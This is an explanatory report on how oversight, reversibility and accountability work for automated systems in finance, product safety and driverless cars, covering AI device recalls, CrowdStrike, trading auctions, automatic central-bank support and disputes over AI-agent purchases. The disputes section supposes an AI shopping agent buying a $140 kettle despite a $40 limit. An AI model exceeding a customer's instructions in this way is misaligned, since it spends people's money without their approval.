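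Problems tended to appear early. Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, then about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. They suggest temporary clearances that would lapse unless the maker supplied confirming evidence. Such clearances would suit products whose faults show up soon after launch, but would do less about faults in later updates.

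The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's figures. The researchers relied on public records, which omit software fixes that makers did not label as recalls.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

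| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The raw difference is threefold, but much of it disappears after adjusting for other features. For a typical device, Ren and colleagues estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, with uncertainty ranges that overlapped almost completely. Whether a device included hardware mattered more. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices.

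The two studies drew on the same FDA list, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because makers have more chances to discover faults in widely used devices. Clinical testing before approval probably helps, but these studies cannot establish how much.

Ren and colleagues also found that the most common problems reported for recalled devices involved how people used them. A test on stored scans can measure a model's accuracy but miss a confusing screen or a doctor who uses the device for the wrong patients.

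### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs deep inside the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but not the small files it used to detect new threats. CrowdStrike sent these files often, because a delay would leave customers open to attack.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file containing a rule that used 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

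Earlier files had not caused trouble because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it. CrowdStrike's checking software was also written on the assumption that all 21 items would be there, and it passed the new file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but some were at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could receive a correction. Staff often had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand, so the repairs took days.

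CrowdStrike later added a check on the number of inputs and tested its files more widely. It began releasing them in stages, first to its own computers and then to growing groups of customers, and let customers choose when to receive them. It also hired outside firms to review its code. A change control plan that covered only new versions of the program would have missed this fault, because the company had treated the file as data.

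### How much a 1% first stage saves

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small share of users and waits before sending it to more. This lowers the harm per minute in the formula for exposure before stop. Suppose a faulty file would crash 8.5 million machines if everyone received it, and the company needs 78 minutes to notice the fault and withdraw the file:

| Release plan | Machines reached before withdrawal |
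|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 8,500,000 |
| 1%, then everyone after 60 minutes | 8,500,000 |
| 1%, then 10% after 30 minutes and 50% after 60 minutes | 4,250,000 |
| 1%, then a wait of at least two hours | 85,000 |

The first stage prevents 99% of the harm only if the company waits long enough to detect the fault. A one-hour wait would prevent none of it here, because the update reaches everyone 18 minutes before the company withdraws it. The company should start the next stage only when it has evidence that the first group is working, and the rollout should stop automatically if crash reports rise.

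A small first stage can also miss a rare fault. If an update crashes one machine in 100,000, there is a 43% chance that none of the first 85,000 machines to receive it will crash. Rare driving errors are even harder to detect. The Austin school district counted about 1.5 Waymo violations a week. If only 1% of the cars there had received the faulty release, the company would have needed about 200 school weeks for a 95% chance of seeing one violation. To find such faults, a company needs simulations and deliberate tests of the dangerous situation.

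Installing software gradually is different from releasing it in stages. Knight's staff installed their new code gradually, but it went live the same morning on every server that had it. The launch limits that the EU's RTS 6 requires for new trading algorithms are closer to a staged release.

### Can aviation's paperwork work for AI?

Aircraft software has to meet a standard called DO-178C. For the most critical software, developers must link every requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test, and link every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no stated purpose counts as a defect even if it works.

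Zietsman (2026) argues in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that this method cannot certify a whole AI system, because nobody can trace a trained model's behaviour back to written requirements line by line, and the model may answer the same question differently each time. But the instructions that a company gives an AI agent are an ordinary document, which people can check for completeness.

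Zietsman proposes that the document link each instruction to a way of checking it, define what counts as sufficient evidence, and state when the document expires. For a refund agent, one instruction might require proof of purchase. The document would then specify a test, such as 200 sample requests with some receipts missing, and a pass mark. It would expire if the company changed its refund policy or the underlying model.

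Knight's failure is a reason to apply such rules to ordinary software. Under DO-178C, the unused Power Peg code would have counted as a defect, and Knight would have had to retest it after the 2005 change.

The case is weaker for AI. A company can write a clear rule that its cars must wait for school buses and link the rule to a test, but the cars may still drive past a bus in a situation the test didn't cover. Zietsman reports that 37% of AI governance documents fell below a quality threshold, but the threshold comes from his own research programme, and he does not show that agents with better documents make fewer mistakes. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic and see aviation's documentation and independent checks as a model for AI, though they too argue by analogy.

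Regulators can approve some automated decision systems as a whole. The FDA approves AI devices by measuring how often they are right, without tracing each answer to a line of code. This works for a monitor with one task but becomes harder as the range of tasks grows.

Aviation's rules on when evidence expires may be its most useful ones for software that keeps changing. Under a related standard, DO-330, a developer who changes a tool used in certification must work out which earlier evidence no longer holds and qualify the tool again. If only the tool's operating environment changes, the developer must show that the new environment is equivalent. A business that rents its AI model from another company could apply the same rule whenever the supplier updates the model. It would rerun the 200 sample requests, then let the new version handle 1% of refunds. If the new version of the refund agent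 described earlier got every refund wrong for 45 minutes, the errors would cost $4,500 instead of $450,000.

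## What is each sector protecting, and how quickly must oversight act?

Financial regulators mainly protect investors and keep markets working, while product-safety regulators protect people from injury. A failure in a market can do most of its damage within minutes. A product defect usually causes harm over months, although a single car crash takes about a second. If oversight is too slow, an authority can slow the system down or automate part of its own response.

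### What the laws protect

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC's job is to protect investors and keep markets fair and orderly. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave a council of regulators the separate task of watching for threats to the whole financial system. Britain divides the work similarly, with the FCA protecting consumers and market integrity and the Bank of England protecting financial stability. Allen (2020), in *Driverless Finance*, defines stability as a condition in which financial firms and markets work well and can absorb shocks, so that they keep providing the funding, risk management and payments the economy needs.

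The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 aims to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury". The 1966 law under which NHTSA regulates cars has a similar aim for road accidents. The word "unreasonable" allows for some injuries. For example, kitchen knives cut people every day but are not recalled for being sharp. Before the CPSC issues a mandatory safety rule, it must find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs.

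### What counts as a failure

Market regulators accept that some investors will lose money. An investor whose shares halve in price has no case to bring to the SEC if the company told the truth and nobody rigged the market. Many firms doing the same thing at once is a greater danger than one investor's loss.

Suppose 20 funds each sell heavily on one day in 20. If they decide independently, six or more will sell on the same day only about once in 3,000 days. If they all follow the same model, all 20 will sell on the same day once in 20 days. Each fund sells equally often in both cases, so a supervisor who inspected the funds one at a time would see no difference.

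AI could make firms more alike. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use game theory in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe, partly because firms' systems learn from common data. Few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so many banks and funds are likely to rent the same ones. The systems can also influence one another without direct contact. When one sells, the price falls, and the others may treat the fall as information and sell too.

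These systems might calm markets most of the time. If they classify a shock as minor, they can buy what others are selling and steady the price. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, therefore expect AI to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones. If they are right, a long quiet period would be poor evidence of safety, and a central bank that watched only day-to-day volatility could conclude that AI had made the system more stable.

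Twenty burns from a faulty kettle are as serious spread over 20 months as on a single day, so a product regulator looks at how many units have the defect and how badly it can hurt someone. It can act after a few injuries or none. Waymo, for example, recalled its whole driverless fleet because of errors involving closed freeway lanes, although they had injured nobody. Cars that share software make the same mistakes, but one car's mistake does not usually cause another's, whereas one fund's selling can cause other funds to sell.

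The two objectives overlap more than the laws suggest. Allen points out that financial crises raise unemployment and poverty, damage health and lead to early deaths. Yet companies test driverless cars at length before selling them, while safety plays a much smaller part in debates about financial algorithms. She argues that regulators should lean toward preventing serious financial harm even when they cannot calculate its probability, and suggests requiring firms to get algorithms approved before using them. Allen says her article is meant to offset work on the benefits of financial technology, not to give a balanced account.

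Requiring approval would prevent some financial faults better than others. A test of Knight's router might have exposed its forgotten code. But 20 identical funds could each pass a test and still sell at the same time, so a regulator would also need to test how their algorithms behave as a group.

### Four time horizons

The table compares how quickly systems act with how quickly people can respond. Most of the figures come from individual cases, so they indicate rough scale and are not averages.

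| | Finance | Household products | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Millionths of a second in a trading race | Most products make no decisions | Fractions of a second |
| Time for harm to build up | 4 minutes for the steep fall in futures in the Flash Crash; 45 minutes at Knight | Months or years, as sales and injuries accumulate | About a second in a crash; weeks for a fault that recurs across a fleet |
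| Time for oversight to act | Under a second for an automatic check; 14 minutes for Citigroup's trader; days or weeks for central bank support | 20 business days to start a Fast Track recall; usually over a year if the maker fights it | The same day for Waymo's flood restrictions; 56 days for its school-bus update |
| Time for rules to change | 5 weeks for the first pauses in single shares after the Flash Crash; nearly 3 years for price bands | 3 years from the Rock 'n Play recall to a US ban on sloping infant sleepers | 2 years from proposal to final rule on crash protection in cars without driver's controls |

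How quickly oversight must act depends more on how fast harm builds up than on how fast each decision is made. A trading algorithm may act in a few millionths of a second, but at Knight a shutdown within minutes would still have prevented most of the loss.

For household products, the worst mismatch comes from the law. A defect that injures one person a month will injure about 12 more people during a year-long case to force a recall, however quickly the regulator's staff identified the defect.

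How quickly oversight of driverless cars must act depends on the harm. A crash is over too quickly for anyone to intervene, but a repeated fault leaves more time. If a fault causes one minor violation a week across a fleet, a fix that takes 56 days allows about eight violations. The same delay would be unacceptable for a fault that killed someone every week.

Central banks may face the largest mismatch of all. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, sets out how a crisis might unfold:

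- Within milliseconds or seconds, AI agents react to news.
- Within minutes or hours, firms withdraw funding and sell risky assets.
- Within hours or days, lenders demand more security from borrowers, which strains the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers.
- Within days or weeks, the authorities respond and firms begin to use the support.

Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. A central bank that needs two days to arrange support can still prevent much of the damage from a five-day bank run, but if the run takes five hours, the support arrives 43 hours after the run has ended. His timings are estimates, since no crisis driven by AI agents has happened yet.

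### Slowing the market with speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to orders. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. IEX uses that time to update the price of certain waiting orders, so that a faster trader cannot take them at an old price.

If every order is delayed equally, the trader who sends an order first still wins the race. Some exchanges have therefore proposed delaying only the orders that accept an existing offer, while letting traders cancel their own offers at once. But a trader could then cancel an offer while an ordinary investor's order to accept it was waiting. In 2020 the SEC refused to let the exchange operator Cboe introduce a four-millisecond delay of this type.

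### Trading in batches

A more thorough change is to stop processing orders one at a time. *Implementation Details for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2014) proposes that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them in an auction at a single price.

Their proposal addresses a problem that arises even when every trading firm has the same equipment and sees the same news. Suppose five firms trade a share, and one is offering to sell at the current price. Then good news raises the share's value. The firm making the offer tries to cancel it while the other four try to buy at the old price. Since the exchange handles one message at a time, the cancellation has only a one-in-five chance of being processed first. The other firms' attempt to trade at the outdated price is called sniping.

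Firms protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, called the spread. In the model that Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, presents, the spread *s* settles where

investor trades per minute × *s*/2 = price jumps per minute × average gain from sniping

if every jump is larger than *s*/2. Suppose nine investors a minute each trade one share, and news moves the share's value by 10 cents once a minute. The equation then gives a spread of two cents. Investors pay one cent each, or nine cents a minute in total, and a successful sniper gains 10 − 1 = 9 cents. Competition leads the firms to spend the whole nine cents on speed. In this model, investors pay for a race that brings them no benefit.

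Firms have spent heavily on speed. In 2010, Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a three-millisecond head start matters only for news that arrives in a particular three-millisecond window of each interval, or 3% of the time. Even then, several fast firms may have seen the news, and they have to compete on price.

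### Evidence on trading races

Aquilina and colleagues measured these races using London Stock Exchange records that included failed messages, such as attempts to buy or cancel that came too late. Ordinary market records cannot show how common races are because they leave out the traders who lose. Races accounted for 22% of trading in the largest London shares, and six firms had 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

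The average race was worth only about £2. Averaged over all trading, the races cost 0.0042% of the amount traded, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that a market design without such races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that the races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. The worldwide figure is less certain than the London ones because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to markets with different rules.

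The small cost per trade helps explain why the system has lasted. An ordinary investor hardly notices 42 pence, whereas a few trading firms share billions and have good reason to resist change. US stock exchanges also benefit, earning more than $1 billion a year from selling fast connections and related technology.

In Budish's later model with Robin Lee and John Shim, an exchange that introduced batch auctions would attract business, but its rivals could then copy it, and competition would remove the profits from both trading fees and fast connections. Each exchange may therefore prefer to keep the current system. Budish thinks regulators might only need to persuade one exchange to start, rather than order all of them to switch.

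The auction design could increase risk for traders who buy in one market and sell in another, if one side of the trade had to wait for an auction. Budish also lists the best interval between auctions as an open research question.

Batching would help oversight mainly by giving firms less reason to skip automatic safety checks. When firms race to trade first, a check that takes 10 millionths of a second can make a firm lose the trade. In an auction held every tenth of a second, the same check takes up one ten-thousandth of the interval. But a tenth of a second is far too short for a person to review anything, and batching would do little to stop 20 funds from selling in the same auction.

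### Support that triggers automatically

A central bank could also speed up its own response. When a shock hits, each bank has to decide whether to stay in the market or run, selling risky assets and withdrawing funding before others do. The first to run get the best prices, and the last may go bankrupt.

A simplified example shows why the speed of official help affects this choice. Suppose an unnecessary run costs a bank $1 million, staying through a crisis costs it $9 million, and the right decision costs nothing. The bank should run if it thinks the chance of a crisis is above 10%. If it knows prompt support would reduce its crisis loss to $4 million, it should run only if the chance is above 20%. Fewer banks will then run at the first bad news, which makes a crisis less likely for all of them.

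For this reason, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that waiting for human approval could make a crisis more likely. They propose lending facilities that open automatically when market indicators cross preset thresholds. Banks would have access to cash and securities, and other large firms in important markets might too. The central bank would decide in advance which collateral to accept and would apply a haircut, which means lending less than the collateral is worth. With a 10% haircut, a bank that pledged $100 million of bonds could borrow $90 million.

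They also suggest a more ambitious version, in which a central bank's own AI would query private firms' systems about how they would react to different measures, then choose one and carry it out, either automatically or with a human on the loop. But they also argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from those in the training data, and this is a reason to doubt the more ambitious version. A fixed threshold is cruder, but officials can examine it beforehand.

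### How firms could exploit a known trigger

A bank that counts on automatic support has less reason to keep cash for emergencies. This is moral hazard, in which protection against a loss encourages people to take more risk. Collateral and haircuts protect the central bank's money, but a bank with plenty of acceptable collateral could still run down its cash.

A firm might also try to set off the trigger. Borrowing $1 billion for a week at one percentage point below the market rate would save it about $190,000. If it could push the indicator over the threshold for less than that, it would make a profit. The central bank could prevent this by charging more than the market rate, so the loan would appeal only to firms that could not borrow elsewhere. It could also use several indicators that no single firm can move.

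AI would make weak triggers easier to find. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, private AI can quickly identify and exploit gaps in regulation, for example by structuring trades so that a bank needs less capital. Danielsson says detailed rules for banks are a good target because they are public and change slowly, and a published trigger would have the same weakness. A secret threshold would be harder to exploit, but banks could no longer be sure when help would come, and that certainty gives them their reason to stay.

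The case for automatic support is based on theory, and its benefits depend on how banks respond as the threshold approaches. An approaching support threshold, unlike an approaching trading halt, gives a sound bank a reason to wait, though a reckless bank may take more risk. A central bank could limit its losses from a badly working trigger by starting with small loans and strict collateral requirements.

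Authorities can also limit AI to detecting problems sooner, which leaves the decision to people and avoids a public trigger. Rathi (2026), who heads the FCA, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day. This approach helps most when detection is the slow step, and less when the delay is in deciding what to do, as at Knight.

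### Do the rules keep up?

In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti compares the dates of EU reforms with those of advances in algorithmic trading software and finds that regulation has consistently trailed the technology. He thinks the gap is now at its widest, about a decade after the last major EU reform, though he calls the method "somewhat simplistic". Comparing dates also doesn't show whether an older rule still works.

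Some older rules should still work well. For example, the Market Access Rule does not need rewriting for each new model, because its limits apply to orders regardless of what produced them. Rules about testing are more likely to go out of date. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that current frameworks for managing model risk depend on fixed, well-specified algorithms that a firm validates once. An agent whose model or behaviour keeps changing is not that kind of algorithm.

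Azzutti suggests extending the approach of the EU's AI Act to trading. He finds its requirements on topics like risk management, data quality and human oversight more detailed than those in the main EU law on algorithmic trading. More detail might fill some gaps, but detailed rules about a particular technology can also become outdated sooner.

Regulators can move quickly after a visible failure such as the Flash Crash, but change is often slower without a crisis. Rathi said that legislation "will never keep up", citing Buy Now Pay Later credit, which lets shoppers pay in instalments and took about six years to come under FCA regulation. The FCA intervened sooner than that, so the date of a new law can overstate how long a regulator did nothing.

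## Which wrong decisions can be undone?

Slow oversight does less damage when someone can reverse a wrong decision. Exchanges can cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices, and banks can return a cardholder's money. But both remedies have deadlines, and reversing one person's loss often creates a loss for someone else. In 2026, card companies gave different answers about who pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing.

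### Three kinds of effect

Some effects of a wrong decision can be reversed. Others are permanent, but money can make up for them, and for some, neither reversal nor money is enough.

| Effect | Example | Remedy | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A share sells for a tenth of its value | The exchange cancels the trade | The buyer gives up an undeserved gain |
| Permanent, but money makes it good | An AI agent cancels a hotel booking, and the only room left costs $80 more | The company pays the $80 | The company, or the customer if it refuses |
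| Neither reversal nor money makes it good | A driverless car kills a pedestrian | Compensation, and a fix that protects other people | The victim and the family, whatever the company pays |

One error can have more than one kind of effect. Delta could refund the cancelled flight, for example, but reportedly could not restore it.

An error can also become harder to undo over time. A company that refunds the wrong customer may easily get the money back the same day, but may have to sue once the customer has spent it.

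### Cancelling a trade at an obviously wrong price

US exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, which is one with an obvious mistake in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the choice of security. In practice, the test is mainly about price. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* compares the price with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before the disputed trade. The trade qualifies for cancellation if the gap reaches these thresholds:

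| Reference price or type of event | Regular hours, for shares without price bands | Before the market opens or after it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| $25.01 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a share last sold for $40 and someone pays $44.50 for it in the evening. The buyer has overpaid by about 11%, which is enough that the trade can be undone. If the buyer had paid $43, the overpayment would be only 7.5% and the trade would stand.

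A broker has to notice a mistaken trade quickly, because IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule* allows only 30 minutes from the trade to ask for a review. The exchange can extend this to up to 60 minutes if the price was off by more than three times the threshold. It notifies the other party and generally decides within 30 minutes of the request. Either side then has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel, and pays $500 if the appeal fails.

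Because of the 30% threshold, a firm gets less relief when its error affects more securities. FINRA's reason is that a widespread error may leave so many trades in doubt that the market needs "immediate finality", meaning that everyone must know at once which trades count.

### Why most mistaken trades stand

Undoing a mistaken trade can harm people who have already relied on it. Suppose a faulty program sells shares in 20 companies too cheaply, including one share worth $100 that it sells for $65. The buyer, who doesn't know about the fault, resells that share for $75. The exchange cancels the first trade, which was 35% below the right price, but not the second, which was 25% below. The buyer still owes the second buyer a share and has to buy one for $100, losing $25 instead of making $10.

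Cancelling the second trade as well would pass the problem to the next person in the chain. If traders expected frequent cancellations, they would hesitate to buy during a sudden fall, when the market most needs buyers.

Most mistaken trades therefore stand under these rules. Under older Nasdaq guidance, a firm may not get a trade cancelled just by saying it entered the order by mistake. A firm that buys 100,000 shares instead of 1,000 at a normal price usually has to keep or resell them. Most of Knight Capital's trades would also fall short of the 30% threshold, since the price moved by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

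Since 2022, US exchanges have allowed even fewer cancellations. The SEC (2022) approved permanent rules for the Cboe BZX exchange on 1 September, and IEX and FINRA changed theirs within about a month. They no longer review most trades made in regular hours in shares that have price bands. The exceptions include trades made when the bands were unavailable and trades that a technical fault let through outside them. Because the bands block extreme prices, exchanges have less need to cancel trades, and traders can be more confident that a completed trade will stand.

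Settlement also limits which trades can be undone. The buyer receives the shares and the seller receives the money at settlement, normally one business day after a US trade. FINRA can cancel several days of trading in a security if all the trades relied on the same badly wrong information about its issuance, but it cannot cancel any that have reached their settlement date. By then, the seller may have used the money to pay someone else, who may have spent it too.

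A firm can still seek compensation when it is too late to cancel a trade. IEX's rule, for example, leaves both sides free to take their dispute to arbitration.

### Getting money back on a card

A chargeback reverses a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. The cardholder's bank refunds the cardholder, then claims the money from the merchant's bank, which passes the cost to the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence, such as proof of delivery.

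*AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, explains who usually pays for a disputed charge. For an online purchase, the merchant bears the loss unless it wins the dispute. If the buyer passed certain identity checks, the cardholder's bank usually bears fraud losses instead. Those checks do not protect the merchant from complaints that the goods were wrong or never arrived.

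A chargeback returns the customer's money but doesn't necessarily return the goods to the merchant. If a customer keeps a $200 coat and wins a dispute over the charge, the merchant loses the coat and the $200, and usually pays a fee as well. The customer can reverse the payment, but the merchant ends up worse off than before the sale.

Merchants accept the risk of chargebacks (reversed card payments) in their contracts with their banks, and can cover it by charging slightly higher prices. The buyer of a mispriced share has no such arrangement, which helps explain why card networks can allow more reversals than exchanges do. Payments in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, have no chargebacks, so the payer normally needs the seller's cooperation to get the money back.

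### When is it cheaper to act first?

A company can compare the cost of checking each decision with the cost of correcting mistakes later. Let *p* be the chance of an error, *L* the loss it causes, *r* the share of the loss that the company recovers and *c* the cost of recovering it. Acting without review is cheaper when

*p* × (*L*(1 − *r*) + *c*) < cost of review and delay

Suppose 1% of an agent's payments are wrong, each wrong payment is for $1,000, and the company recovers 90% of the money at a cost of $50. A wrong payment then costs the company $150, which is the $100 it doesn't recover plus the $50 spent on recovery. The expected cost is 1% of that, or $1.50 per payment. If reviewing each payment first costs $2, the company saves money by letting the agent pay and correcting mistakes afterwards.

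If the company cannot recover anything and spends nothing trying, the expected cost is $10 per payment. The $2 review is then worthwhile.

Recovery is worthwhile only when it brings back more money than it costs. With the same 90% recovery rate and $50 cost, a company that pursued a $40 error would spend $50 to get back $36. Errors below about $56 aren't worth pursuing, so a small error can be unrecoverable in practice even when the rules allow a refund.

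The rule assumes that review catches every error. In the example without recovery, if reviewers catch only half the errors, review still saves $5 per payment, more than its $2 cost. If they catch fewer than one in five, review costs more than it saves. Repeated approval dulls attention, so a company should measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before relying on them.

The answer also depends on whose losses the company counts. If it recovers $900 through a chargeback and the merchant cannot get the goods back, the merchant loses that $900. The error then costs the two businesses $1,050 in total, or an expected $10.50 per payment. A $2 review would be worth its cost to the two together, although the company would skip it if it counted only its own losses.

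### Where the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule also assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue of software. Suppose the company makes 10,000 of these payments a day. If errors are independent, about 100 payments are wrong each day and cost the company $15,000 after recovery, while reviewing every payment would cost $20,000.

Now suppose the errors come from a shared fault that makes every payment wrong on one day in 100. The chance that any one payment is wrong is still 1%, so the rule gives the same answer. But on the bad day, the company pays out $10 million by mistake and has to recover it from thousands of recipients at once. If it gets back only half because many have already spent the money, the day costs $5.5 million. That averages $5.50 per payment over the 100 days, so full review would have been cheaper.

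Reviewing only one payment in every 100 would be cheaper still, at $200 a day, and staff would discover the fault after about 100 payments. They would miss most isolated errors, but the company can afford to correct those later.

Many small disputes can also cost a merchant more than the refunds. In the United States and several other regions, Visa monitors merchants whose fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and reach 1.5% of sales made without the physical card. In one of Chargeflow's hypothetical scenarios, customers dispute 0.6% of a merchant's ordinary orders and 6% of those placed by AI agents. If agents place a fifth of all orders, the overall rate is 1.68%. The merchant could then face fees, even though each customer can get a refund.

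Late discovery also changes the answer, because the $1.50 figure assumes that the company finds every mistaken payment in time to recover most of the money. If it loses the full $1,000 on each one it finds too late, skipping review remains cheaper only if it catches at least about 94% of them before the deadline. Share trading allows very little time to catch mistakes. Knight's router ran for 45 minutes, so a 30-minute deadline would have passed for its earliest trades before anyone disconnected it.

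The rule is least suitable for deaths and serious injuries. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million the same as a 1% chance of losing $1,000, because both have an expected cost of $10. Although regulators sometimes put a money value on lives saved when they decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, no payment restores the person who died, and the company that saves money by skipping a check rarely suffers the injury itself.

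There is often no time to review a decision while a car is moving, so the useful comparison is between driving on and a safer action, such as stopping before a flooded road.

### Disputes over what an AI agent bought

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy a kettle for up to $40, and it buys one for $140. The customer gave the agent permission to shop, so this isn't ordinary card fraud, but nobody approved that purchase. Breeden listed handling such disputes among the biggest issues that shopping agents raise for regulators and the payments industry.

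US law does not clearly settle whether a purchase made by a customer's AI agent can count as unauthorised. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a purchase is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it. A customer who let an agent shop may therefore be unable to call its purchase unauthorised, although Chargeflow notes that regulators have not yet applied either definition to AI agents.

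The payment companies' published positions differ:

| Company | Position in 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | The cardholder is responsible for what a registered agent provider does | How a bank should apply this in a dispute |
| Mastercard | Digital credentials link each agent to a particular user | Who pays when the agent makes a mistake |
| American Express | It will protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error | When the protection starts, and whether merchants bear any of the cost |
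| OpenAI | Customers approve each purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it |

Visa's October 2026 rules also require an agent to buy only within the customer's criteria. Buying the $140 kettle breaks that requirement, but the rules make the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes. Visa has not created a separate procedure for such cases, so banks must use the ordinary dispute categories. TinyFish, a software company's newsletter, likewise found no category for agents' mistakes in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides.

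American Express announced more generous protection for customers in April 2026. To qualify, the customer must have authorised the agent, and the agent must have sent the company a verified record of what the customer wanted. American Express often acts as the customer's bank, the card network and the merchant's bank, so it can offer this protection without needing thousands of other banks to agree. The protection applies "in the future", so there is no record yet of how American Express handles claims.

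Much of the industry's work concerns evidence. Merchants often defend themselves against chargebacks by showing that the order came from the customer's own device. When an AI agent places the order, the merchant's records may show only the AI company's computers. Mastercard, Google and others are therefore building signed records of what the customer approved. In September 2026, EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, published a draft for a shared service that would store these records, but it does not address who pays.

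For the kettle, a record of the $40 limit would prove that the agent exceeded its instructions. A record of the request would be less useful if the customer had asked for "a good kettle" and disliked the choice. ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026 for some US subscribers, avoids much of this uncertainty by asking the customer to approve the merchant, items, price and delivery details, and to approve again if an important detail changes.

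The European Commission proposed a more flexible arrangement on 11 November 2026. Under its Digital Fairness Act, customers would choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every purchase, none, or only those that meet certain criteria, such as a price above a set amount. They could change the setting at any time. The agent would always have to ask for confirmation when its provider was being paid to suggest the deal or had another conflict of interest.

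The proposal would leave who pays for a misunderstood instruction to the national law of the 27 member states, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by an Irish law firm. The proposal also excludes financial services from its rules on agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

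Britain is at an earlier stage. In a 2026 consultation, the Treasury acknowledged that its payment rules predate AI and asked what should change on identity checks, consent and liability, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation*. An FCA review had found that the rules assume a person approves each transaction, as the payments firm GoCardless reported in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026).

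There is little evidence yet on how often these disputes will arise. Fortune (2026) reported in April that few people were using agents to make purchases, and Chargeflow found no public figure for the share of agents' orders that customers dispute.

Refund rules will affect how much freedom an agent should have. Suppose 1% of its purchases are wrong and checking one takes $2 worth of the customer's time. If the customer can't recover any money, it is worth confirming every purchase above $200. If a protection scheme returns 90% of the price after $50 worth of effort, that threshold rises to $1,500.

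## Who is accountable for a decision that no person made?

In finance, a licensed firm is accountable for everything its trading software does, and named people inside the firm are accountable for its controls. In product safety, the maker pays for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. Neither approach requires finding a person who made the decision that went wrong. Both work less well when a system causes more harm than its owner can pay for, and product liability is hard to use when several systems cause harm together.

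### The chief executive's signature

The Market Access Rule requires automatic checks on orders. It also requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm has reviewed its controls and that they comply with the rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the certificate is meant to make senior managers examine the controls regularly. SEC staff can also use it when they inspect a firm. The commission expected the rule to cover about 1,375 brokers.

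The signature provides little assurance if the person signing has not checked anything. Knight Capital's 2012 certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Wedbush Securities Inc* describes how the president of another broker, Wedbush, relied on an internal audit that did not mention market-access controls.

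In December 2016 the SEC (2016) charged a chief executive over this certificate for the first time. Paul Davis, of the Utah broker Wilson-Davis, had signed it without being familiar with the rule or knowing who at the firm was responsible for complying with it. He agreed to pay $25,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The firm's main offence was breaking the rules on short selling, which is selling shares one does not own, and the case did not involve a software failure.

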